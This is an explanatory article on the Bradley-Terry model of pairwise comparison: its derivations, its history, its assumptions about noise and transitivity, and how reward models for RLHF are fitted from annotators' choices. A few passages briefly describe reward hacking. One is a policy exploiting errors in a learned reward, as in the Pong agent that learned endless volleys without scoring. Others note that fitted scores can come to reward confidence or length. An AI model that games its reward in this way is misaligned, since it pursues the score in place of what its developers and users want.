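# The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preference and its use in policy optimisation

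## Turning pairwise judgements into a score

The Bradley-Terry (BT) model is a statistical model of comparisons between two items. It gives each item a numerical score, and the probability that one item beats the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Statisticians have used it to rank chess players, wines, universities and academic journals. AI developers use it to turn people's choices between two answers into a numerical target for training a language model.

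The raw material is a judgement between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people on 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. If the annotator registers this preference with a click, the training data gain one triple made up of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The triple doesn't record how much better the second answer was, or whether the annotator chose it for its accuracy or its caution.

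Developers could instead ask for marks out of ten, and some do collect richer labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists projects that gathered rankings of several responses, and one that had annotators score six or more outputs from 1 to 5 and then rank them. But marks only help if each annotator uses the scale consistently over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, and gave this as their main reason for asking for comparisons.

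The researchers' experiment comparing the two formats did not test human consistency, because it replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. They trained on the program's comparisons in one condition and on its exact scores in the other. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better. The researchers attributed this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes exact scores hard for a network to fit. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better. The claim about human consistency therefore rests on the researchers' experience with annotators, but the experiment showed that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when perfect scores are available.

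Comparisons are also quick to make. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, while writing a model answer takes far longer. Liu and colleagues point out that for qualities such as tone or politeness, there may be no single correct answer. The weakness of comparisons is that they record only what someone picked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Any score fitted to such choices will reward confidence too.

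### From scores to probabilities

When many annotators compare the same two responses, some will prefer one and some the other. The preference probability, written P(y ≻ y' | x), is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. Each judgement is one random draw with that probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this probability as a property of the annotator population that the fitted scores have to approximate.

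The BT model gives each response a score r(x,y), which reinforcement learning researchers call its reward, and sets

P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y'))]

This is the ratio form. If exp(r) is a response's strength, then its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength: a response of strength 3 beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x,y)) gives the logistic form, which is the one that most papers on language models use:

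P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Other S-shaped curves would also turn a gap into a probability, and the choice of this one needs assumptions of its own. The formula gives these values:

| Score gap | Odds of winning | Preference probability |
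|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), of the preferred response winning, so each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The probability rises less evenly, by 38 percentage points as the gap grows from 0 to 2 but by only 10 as it grows from 2 to 4.

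*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104, so a score of 5 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them, partly because the comparisons could not determine where zero should be.

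Score differences also add. If y leads y' by one point and y' leads y'' by one point, then y leads y'' by two, and the model predicts that 88% of annotators will prefer y to y'' even if nobody has compared them. Annotators therefore don't need to compare every pair, but the model assumes that people's preferences follow this pattern, and that assumption can be false.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap between the two scores, because people make mistakes even on obvious choices. Under that assumption the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%, and a gap of 4 gives 93% instead of the plain formula's 98%.

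### How the score enters training

A language model can be treated as a policy, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes those probabilities so that the responses people prefer become more likely. It starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Liu and colleagues divide the training that follows into three stages.

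Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good answers written by people. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy μ, which is the starting point for later training and stays fixed throughout it.

Next, developers collect annotators' comparisons of the language model's outputs and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns the score r(x,y). They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer, which predicts words, with one that returns a single number. In LLaMA 7B, for instance, the network condenses the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. Developers fit the reward model by finding the weights that make the annotators' choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.

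In the last stage the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that score well. The objective is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

Here E is an average over prompts and the policy's responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ μ), is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that μ rarely produces. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

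The reward model is an estimate, and it is most reliable on responses like those that people compared. Training a policy to maximise its score will exploit its errors elsewhere. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons while the agent learns. The KL penalty offers a different protection by keeping the language model close to its starting behaviour, which limits how far it can exploit a faulty score.

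### From handwriting samples to language models

The idea of recovering a scale from comparisons is about ninety years older than its use on language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a method for placing things such as weights or handwriting specimens on a scale by having people compare them two at a time. He later applied it to attitudes, including those toward capital punishment. Thurstone's model is closely related to BT but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. In practice the two usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

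The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the BT formula while working out how to rate chess players from tournament results. His paper appeared in 1929, though Hamilton and colleagues date it to 1928. Little work followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula, which was named after them. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose from a set of options, which is why many papers write "Bradley-Terry-Luce" or BTL.

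Arpad Elo's chess rating system uses the same curve in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning, so one point of BT score is worth about 174 Elo points. AI developers also use the Elo scale. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their responses at each step of the conversation, then estimated each model's Elo score from the choices.

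Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small problems, often with hand-picked features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought this approach into modern reinforcement learning by using deep neural networks. Their annotators watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent moving a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and picked the better one. A network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, the sum of those rewards was the clip's score, and the BT formula linked the two scores to the annotator's choice. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while new comparisons came in.

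With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, results varied from game to game, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves supplied in less than an hour. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The same description fits a good answer to most questions, and the method can be applied to text by replacing the clip with a written response.

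### The model's place in current practice

Recent surveys and textbooks still treat BT as the default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes "the most common reward-model objective" as based on BT, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* presents it as the standard design for reward models of 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it as heavily used in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it as the basis of the canonical RLHF framework and identifies it with the binary logit, a standard economic model of a choice between two options.

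These are specialists' descriptions of common practice, not counts of working systems, and they don't all agree. *CDRRM* (2026) describes BT reward models as the traditional approach and reports that the field has shifted towards generative reward models, which write out a chain of reasoning or a critique when evaluating a response. It also proposes a generative method, so its account of the shift may favour that approach. Yet *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which also proposes a newer method that grades responses against explicit criteria, still reports that alignment typically relies on a reward model trained on BT-style comparisons.

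Human preference is also used less than before in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer directly. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to RLHF, because a program that verifies a proof cannot grade helpfulness or tone.

BT can be used in training in two ways. In the pipeline above, developers use it to fit a reward, and the policy then maximises the scores rather than the preference probabilities. Other methods put the probabilities into the objective. Liu and colleagues describe one such family, due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024), in which the reward rises with the probability that people prefer the policy's responses to those of the reference policy, again with a KL penalty. In the simplest version, the reward is the policy's win rate, its average preference probability against a stated opponent. These objectives require probabilities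 for pairs that no annotator has seen. BT can supply them by passing a score gap through σ, but so can a pairwise preference model, a network that reads both responses together and assumes no scores.

Maximising average score and maximising win rate can favour different policies, even when both objectives use the same BT scores. Suppose the opponent's responses always score 0 and there is no KL penalty. Policy A always writes a response that scores 1, so its average score is 1 and its win rate is 73%. Policy B writes a response that scores 4 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average score is higher, at 1.5, but its win rate is only 63%, the average of 98% and 27%. The curve is nearly flat at large score leads, so B's excellent responses gain too little in win rate to make up for its poor ones.

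## The assumptions behind the logistic form

Other S-shaped curves also flatten at large score gaps, but at different speeds from the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty arguments that lead to the logistic curve. Three of them start from claims about how people choose that could be false: that annotators' impressions are noisy in a particular way, that the other options on offer don't change the odds between two responses, and that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons.

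### Noisy impressions

Suppose an annotator perceives the score of each response y as r(x,y) + ε, where ε is random noise, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone, who had the same idea, called the noisy perceptions "discriminal processes".

The preference probability then depends on the distribution of the noise. The BT formula follows if the noise for each response is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail of high values. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

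Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Holman and Marley. It uses the fact that a Gumbel draw equals −log E, where E is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with an average of 1. Response y beats y' when

r(x,y) − log E > r(x,y') − log E'

which rearranges to

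E / exp(r(x,y)) < E' / exp(r(x,y'))

Each response again has an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(r(x,y)) for y and exp(r(x,y')) for y', and the response with the shorter wait wins. The probability that a response wins is its share of the total rate, which is the ratio form of BT. The argument works for any number of responses, so it also covers an annotator who picks the best of several.

Hamilton and colleagues recount an explanation for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh offered in 1967, in which many small, independent stimuli make up an impression. If the impression is the average of these stimuli, its noise approaches the normal distribution, and Thurstone's model follows. If the impression is the strongest stimulus, its noise approaches the Gumbel distribution for most familiar kinds of stimulus. An annotator who judges an answer by its most striking feature would then follow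 BT, while one who averages over all its features would follow Thurstone's model. This explanation makes Gumbel noise plausible, but it isn't evidence that annotators judge answers by their most striking feature.

The preference probability describes a randomly drawn annotator, so ε has to include both the inconsistency in one person's judgements and the differences between people. The derivation also requires ε to have the same distribution for every response and to be independent between the two responses in a pair.

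### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's derivation makes no mention of impressions. Let annotators pick the best response from a large set T, and write P_T(a) for the probability that they pick a. The choice axiom concerns what happens when they choose from a smaller set S taken from T:

P_S(a) = P_T(a) / (sum of P_T(k) over all responses k in S)

Removing options therefore scales up the remaining probabilities by the same factor. Suppose annotators who see four responses pick a 40% of the time, b 30%, c 20% and d 10%. If they see only a and b, they must pick a with probability 40/(40 + 30), or about 57%. This is the BT formula, with each response's share of the full vote as its strength. The odds of a over b stay at 4 to 3 regardless of which other responses are shown, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

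Luce defended the axiom by imagining that a person first narrows the options to a shortlist and then picks from it. He argued that the choice of shortlist should not affect the final probabilities for a simple decision, but accepted that it probably would for a complex one. Choosing between two long answers to a medical question looks more like a complex decision.

### Additive log-odds

The statistician I. J. Good took a third approach in 1955. Write L(a,b) for the log-odds that a beats b, and assume that for any three responses

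L(a,b) + L(b,c) = L(a,c)

If log-odds are additive, each response a can be given a score r(a) = L(a,o), where o is any fixed reference response. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their log-odds, so L(o,b) = −r(b), and additivity gives L(a,b) = L(a,o) + L(o,b) = r(a) − r(b). The log-odds equal a difference between scores, which is the BT model. Assuming additive log-odds is therefore equivalent to assuming BT.

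Thomas Jech argued for this rule in 1983 by considering how to compare a with c when they have never met but can each be compared with b. In his indirect contest, a wins if a beats b and b beats c, while c wins if c beats b and b beats a. Any other result is undecided. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, a wins the indirect contest with probability 0.5625 and c wins with probability 0.0625. The odds are therefore 9 to 1, the product of the two 3 to 1 odds. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues consider "a little bold". The calculation only gives the odds for an indirect contest, so it takes data to establish whether annotators who read a and c side by side produce the same odds.

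### A test on three responses

Additive log-odds give BT a consequence that researchers can check without estimating any scores. For any three responses,

P(a≻b) P(b≻c) P(c≻a) = P(b≻a) P(c≻b) P(a≻c)

Three separate judgements can form a loop in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The Bradley-Terry model allows such loops, because noisy judgements will sometimes produce them, but it requires a loop to be equally probable in either direction.

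| | P(a≻b) | P(b≻c) | P(a≻c) | Loop a, b, c | Reverse loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.056 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.056 |
| Fails | 75% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.113 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.050 |

No BT scores can reproduce the failing row, even though nothing about it looks irrational. Most people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, and the widest majority is between the best response and the worst. The 75% preferences for a over b and for b over c each require a gap of 1.1 points, so a must lead c by 2.2, but the 80% preference for a over c requires a gap of only 1.4.

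If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, BT holds exactly when every triple passes the test. The test requires repeated judgements of all three pairs in a triple, so researchers cannot run it directly on a dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt.

BT suits league tables because the same equation follows from assuming that win totals carry all the information about the scores. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one contains a loop in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the other contains the reverse loop. Every response has the same number of wins in both, so under this assumption the datasets must be equally probable, which implies the triple-product condition. Bühlmann and Huber derived BT this way in 1963. Joe and Henery later derived it by considering all the probabilities that give each response as many expected wins as it actually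 won, and choosing those with the greatest entropy, which build in the least extra structure.

### Normal noise and the limits of pairwise data

In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed an alternative to BT and Thurstone's normal-noise model. In his model, each option has a threshold and the chooser has a fluctuating level of excitation. If the level exceeds only one option's threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds both, the chooser picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the level is drawn again. Yellott proved that, for pairs, this is equivalent to a noise model in which the difference between the two options' noise terms follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle.

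Each model predicts P(a≻c) from the other two probabilities. If P(a≻b) and P(b≻c) are equal, the predictions are:

| P(a≻b) and P(b≻c) | BT | Thurstone | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

These differences are small. Even if researchers knew the two 75% figures exactly, they would need about 2,800 judgements of a against c before the gap between 90.0% and 91.1% reached two standard errors. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's own data very well. The models differ more in their odds for lopsided pairs. In the bottom row, the odds that a beats c are 81 to 1 under BT, about 190 to 1 under Thurstone's model and 49 to 1 under Dawkins's.

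Researchers could not conclude that the noise was Gumbel even if they had unlimited pairwise data and BT fitted it perfectly. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that independent-noise models match BT on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise draws has a logistic distribution. Yellott later showed that noise distributions other than the Gumbel also have this property.

Yellott's argument breaks a distribution into waves, each with a size and a phase, which is the wave's position along the axis. When one draw is subtracted from another, independent draw from the same distribution, the phases cancel and only the sizes remain. Two noise distributions with the same wave sizes but different phases therefore give identical predictions for every pair. Yellott used an example constructed by the mathematician R. G. Laha, a distribution that is not Gumbel but for which the difference between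 two independent draws is still logistic. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarked that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Because such a distribution exists, even perfect pairwise data cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel.

Choices from three options can distinguish noise distributions that pairwise choices cannot. If annotators choose from every pair and also from all three responses together, the three-way choices depend on two differences between noise draws, whose joint distribution preserves the phase information that a single difference loses. Yellott proved that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise makes this full set of choices consistent with Luce's axiom.

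Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent draws is normal, the draws themselves must be normal. Pairwise data could therefore in principle confirm Thurstone's noise distribution but not BT's. Both results depend on independence. If an annotator's mood raises the impression of both responses by the same amount, the effect cancels out and cannot be detected from the choice.

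Yellott also conjectured that choices from three options would identify every type of noise, not just Gumbel. He later disproved this by finding two different types of noise that give the same probabilities for every choice from three options. Rockwell and Yellott generalised the counterexample in *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* (1979), showing that for any number of options, there are two types of noise that give the same probabilities for all choices from up to that many options but different ones when one more is added. The Gumbel result still holds, because its proof relies on a property of the Gumbel distribution that the counterexamples lack.

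In preference training, developers who show annotators two responses at a time can test the logistic curve but not the assumptions about noise behind it. They don't need those assumptions to predict pairwise choices, but the assumptions matter when developers use the fitted strengths to predict choices from larger sets.

### Transitivity conditions

Every BT model is transitive, but transitivity comes in several strengths. Each condition in the table below assumes that a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, and restricts how often a beats c. Each example meets the condition in its own row and, except in the last row, fails the condition in the next.

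| Condition | Requirement | Example: a over b, b over c, a over c |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(a≻c) is at least 50% | 75%, 75%, 60% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(a≻c) is at least the smaller of the other two | 90%, 70%, 80% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(a≻c) is at least the larger of the other two | 80%, 60%, 80% |
| Linear stochastic transitivity | Every probability is a strictly rising function F of a score gap | 75%, 75%, 80% |
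| Bradley-Terry | F is the logistic function | 75%, 75%, 90% |

The example for strong transitivity fails the linear condition. Since b beats c more than half the time, b would need a higher score than c. Then a would lead c by more than it leads b, so a should beat c more than 80% of the time.

The row that failed the triple-product test is the example for linear transitivity. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce its probabilities only if the curve F gives 75% at a gap of one and 80% at a gap of two. Thurstone's model also meets the linear condition, with the cumulative normal curve as F.

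Finding a consistent majority ranking therefore confirms only the weakest condition in the table. If that condition fails, the majority preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can represent them, whichever increasing function maps score differences to probabilities.

### Buses and near-duplicates

Yellott found another assumption that singles out Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and is then offered k identical cups of each but can still pick only one. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel draws is distributed like a single draw plus log k, so duplication raises the best score for each drink by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. With normal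 noise, the largest draw varies less as k grows, so the favourite drink gains a larger share.

The same arithmetic gives implausible results when only one of the options has a duplicate. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using one recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of a Beethoven symphony. Economists now usually illustrate it with buses. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. All three options have equal strength, so Luce's axiom gives each a probability of one third, which raises the chance of going by bus from one half to two thirds.

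Most people would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to split the rest. The odds of the car over the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1 when the blue bus arrives, which violates the axiom. The fault lies in the assumption of independent noise. The model draws noise separately for each bus, but a traveller who feels like taking the bus today will find both buses more appealing.

This objection does not carry over directly to pairwise training data. In any pairing of the car and the two buses, each option wins half the time. Three equal scores reproduce these rates exactly, and the rates pass the triple-product test. The wrong prediction appears only when all three options are offered together. The objection does apply when annotators rank several responses and developers model those rankings with Luce's axiom. If two of the responses were nearly identical, the model would predict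 too often that one of them ranks first.

But a small change to the example makes similarity a problem for pairs as well. Suppose an annotator is torn between a concise answer c and a detailed answer b, and let a be b with one spelling mistake corrected. Nearly everyone who compares a with b will prefer a, say 95%. Correcting a typo does little for someone who wants a concise answer, so P(b≻c) might be 50% and P(a≻c) 52%. BT cannot reproduce this, because if b and c have equal scores, a must beat c as often as it beats b, 95% of the time. These illustrative numbers also violate strong stochastic transitivity, so replacing the logistic curve with another wouldn't help.

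Suppose annotators prefer answer a to answer b 95% of the time, even though the two are almost identical. Because the answers share so much, the noise in an annotator's impressions of them largely cancels, and a tiny advantage decides the choice. The noise doesn't cancel this way when two answers are very different. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of noise for both kinds of pair, so it can only fit the 95% with a large difference in score between a and b, which then carries over to their comparisons with every other answer.

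Luce found a further problem with sets of three or more responses. Suppose annotators sometimes pick the best response by taking their strongest impression, and sometimes pick the worst by taking their weakest. Luce's axiom cannot describe both sets of choices unless all the responses are equally popular. By Yellott's uniqueness result, the choices of the best response require Gumbel noise, but picking the weakest impression reverses the sign of the noise, so it is no longer Gumbel. This conflict does not arise in a single pair, because choosing the better response also determines which one is worse.

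### What the scores can and cannot tell

Because only score differences matter, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives an answer about tax law 3 and an answer about gardening 2, that difference came from the network's design and training, and the comparisons did not determine it.

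The same problem can arise within a prompt. If annotators compare a with b and c with d but never compare across those pairs, their choices determine the reward difference within each pair but not between the pairs. A reward model will still assign a difference between the pairs by generalising from responses to other prompts.

The unit of measurement is also a convention. Suppose the noise has scale s, so that typical errors are s times larger than in the standard Gumbel distribution. The preference probability becomes σ((u − u')/s), where u and u' are the true values of the two responses. Doubling both the true values and s has no observable effect, because the probability stays the same. BT fixes the unit by setting s to 1, which gives each impression a standard deviation of about 1.28 points.

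A score gap therefore measures a difference in value relative to the noise. Suppose one response is better than another by 2 units of true value. With noise of scale 1, annotators prefer it 88% of the time, and the BT score gap is 2. With noise of scale 4, perhaps because the question is hard to judge, they prefer it 62% of the time, and the gap is only 0.5. We cannot tell from the smaller gap alone whether the responses are close in quality or the annotators are unsure.

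Even the relative sizes of score gaps depend on the assumed curve. Under BT, a response that wins 99% of comparisons has a lead 4.2 times as large as one that wins 75%. Under Thurstone's normal curve, the lead is only 3.4 times as large. The two models can give nearly the same predictions and still assign different relative leads to an overwhelming win. The policy that maximises average score depends on the size of these leads, which the data determine least precisely at the extremes, where one of the two outcomes almost never appears.

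### When winners and losers are independent

The derivations so far start from a person making a choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the dataset instead. It treats each training example as a prompt, a winner and a loser drawn at random from a distribution P(x, y⁺, y⁻). The probability that y is preferred to y' for prompt x is then the fraction of comparisons between them for that prompt that y wins.

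Their theorem gives a condition under which BT describes these probabilities. Suppose that, once the prompt is known, the winner comes from one distribution p₊(y|x) and the loser comes independently from another, p₋(y|x). BT then holds, with the score

r(x,y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]

The proof compares the two possible orders. The example with y as winner and y' as loser has probability proportional to p₊(y|x) p₋(y'|x), and the reverse has probability proportional to p₊(y'|x) p₋(y|x). Dividing the first by the second gives odds in the ratio form again, with a strength for y divided by a strength for y', where each strength is p₊/p₋.

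For example, a strong model might supply the winners and a weak model the losers. The strong model writes a 60% of the time, and b and c 20% each. The weak model writes a and b 20% of the time each, and c 60%. The strengths of a, b and c are then 3, 1 and 1/3, so a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 75% and a beats c 90%, as in the row that passed the triple-product test.

No annotator judged the responses in this example. The score measures how much more likely the strong model was to write a response than the weak model was. If the strong model also writes longer answers, the score will reward length, and BT will still fit perfectly. A BT model can therefore describe the dataset correctly and still be a poor guide to what people want.

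Conversely, if BT describes the preference probabilities in P, then some distribution Q with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, though winners and losers need not be independent in P itself. Pukdee and colleagues construct Q by drawing losers from any base distribution that gives every response a positive probability. They draw winners from the same distribution after multiplying each response's probability by exp(r(x,y)) and rescaling. The scores they recover match the originals up to a constant for each prompt.

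Independence between the winner and loser is enough to guarantee BT, but finding dependence in a dataset doesn't show that BT is wrong. Suppose developers always show annotators two different responses, and annotators choose between them exactly as BT predicts. If response a won, the loser must be a different response, so the winner and loser are dependent even though BT holds.

Pukdee and colleagues nonetheless treat strong dependence as a warning sign, such as when developers make a winning response by editing the losing one. If each corrected answer always beats its original, its preference probability is 100%, which no finite score gap can produce. They suggest standard statistical tests of independence for simple settings, but acknowledge that testing may be difficult with high-dimensional data such as text. Developers who generate their own comparisons can more easily ensure independence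 by drawing winners and losers from separate generators.

### The separate assumptions

When annotators choose between two responses, the BT formula combines several assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

- Each response has one score for a given prompt, and that score stays the same whichever response it meets. An answer cannot be especially good against one particular rival, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle.
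- Every pair has the same amount of noise. The corrected typo breaks this assumption, and so does any mixture of easy and hard questions if the developers read score gaps as differences in quality.
- Annotators always pick a winner. The two preference probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "about the same", and an annotator who sees no difference has to guess.
- The order of presentation has no effect. The formula contains no term for which response appeared first or on the left, although annotators may favour one position.
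- All judgements come from one population with one set of preference probabilities. If two groups of annotators each follow BT with different scores, their pooled choices will generally not follow BT, and the mix of people who happened to do the labelling will affect the result.

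## Fitting the scores, and what the fit recovers

To find the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. A comparison adds little to this loss if the model gave the recorded choice a high probability, and a lot if it gave it a low one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

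### A single update

The gradient of one comparison's loss is −σ(r(x,y⁻) − r(x,y⁺)) for the winner's score and the negative of that for the loser's. Its size is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that didn't happen. A gradient step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is larger the more wrong the model was. With a learning rate of 0.1, each score moves by 0.05 if the two were equal, by 0.012 if the winner already led by 2, and by 0.088 if it trailed by 2. Elo's rule for updating chess ratings after a game has the same form.

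In a reward model, a network with weights θ computes the scores, and the gradient becomes

−σ(r(x,y⁻) − r(x,y⁺)) [∇r(x,y⁺) − ∇r(x,y⁻)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Changing the weights to separate these two responses also changes the scores of every other response, which is how the model comes to score answers that nobody has judged.

If each response instead has its own freely adjustable score, the loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. At the minimum, the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel. For a response i that annotators compared n_ij times with each response j, this means

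wins of i = Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j)

In other words, the best scores make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

### When the scores have no limit

Sometimes no finite scores satisfy this equation. If response a won all ten of its comparisons, its expected number of wins would have to be ten, but σ is always below 1, so the expected number is always less than ten. No matter how high a's score is, raising it further reduces the loss.

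The same thing happens if a group of responses has never lost to the responses outside it, because raising all the group's scores equally makes every win over an outsider more probable and leaves the probabilities within the group unchanged. Finite best scores exist, and are unique up to an added constant, if each group has at least one win over the other however the responses are divided in two. Moving the groups far apart would then make some recorded win extremely improbable. If no comparison links two groups, each can have finite scores, but the gap between them is arbitrary.

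Preference datasets for language models usually fail this condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that annotators typically compare each response with just one other, once. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes has far more data per item. The version described in the paper had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

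With one label per pair, one response has won every comparison between the two, so fitting freely adjustable scores pushes them apart without limit. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer y to y', which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Fitting to a single label pushes the gap towards plus infinity 60% of the time and towards minus infinity 40% of the time.

Reward models partly avoid this because all the comparisons share one set of weights. The score can be a weighted sum of features, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Springall. Fitting BT is then the same as logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Similar pairs with opposite labels pull the weights in opposite directions, and the gaps stay finite as long as no setting of the weights ranks every winner above its loser.

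Large networks often have such a setting. A final layer with 4,096 inputs can reproduce any labels on 4,096 pairs if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. The score gaps then keep growing as long as training continues, although under plain gradient descent each extra point eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. Developers can limit the gaps by stopping early or penalising large scores, but the size of the gaps then depends partly on those decisions as well as on the annotators.

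Sun and colleagues proved that sparse comparisons can be enough in principle. If the true reward is a smooth function of the response's features, and training gets close to the best available fit, a suitable network's score gaps converge to the true ones over most of the feature space as comparisons accumulate. Their error bound for a gap has p(1−p) in the denominator, where p is a preference probability, so lopsided pairs are the hardest to measure. The same factor appears when annotators judge one pair repeatedly. With 100 judgements, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.2 if the true probability is 50%, but 0.7 if it is 98%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

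### The closest Bradley-Terry model

The fitted score gaps can converge to true gaps only if some set of scores reproduces the annotators' preference probabilities. If no such scores exist, more data cannot make the fit correct, though the fitted gaps still converge to fixed values.

Pukdee and colleagues showed that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

E[ KL( P(y≻y'|x) ‖ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ) ]

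where the average is over the pairs that annotators compared. The KL divergence here is between two coin flips, one with the true preference probability p and one with the fitted probability q, and equals p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)). The fit is therefore a projection: of all the BT models, it is the closest to the true preferences by this measure. Each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it, and pairs they never compared don't count at all.

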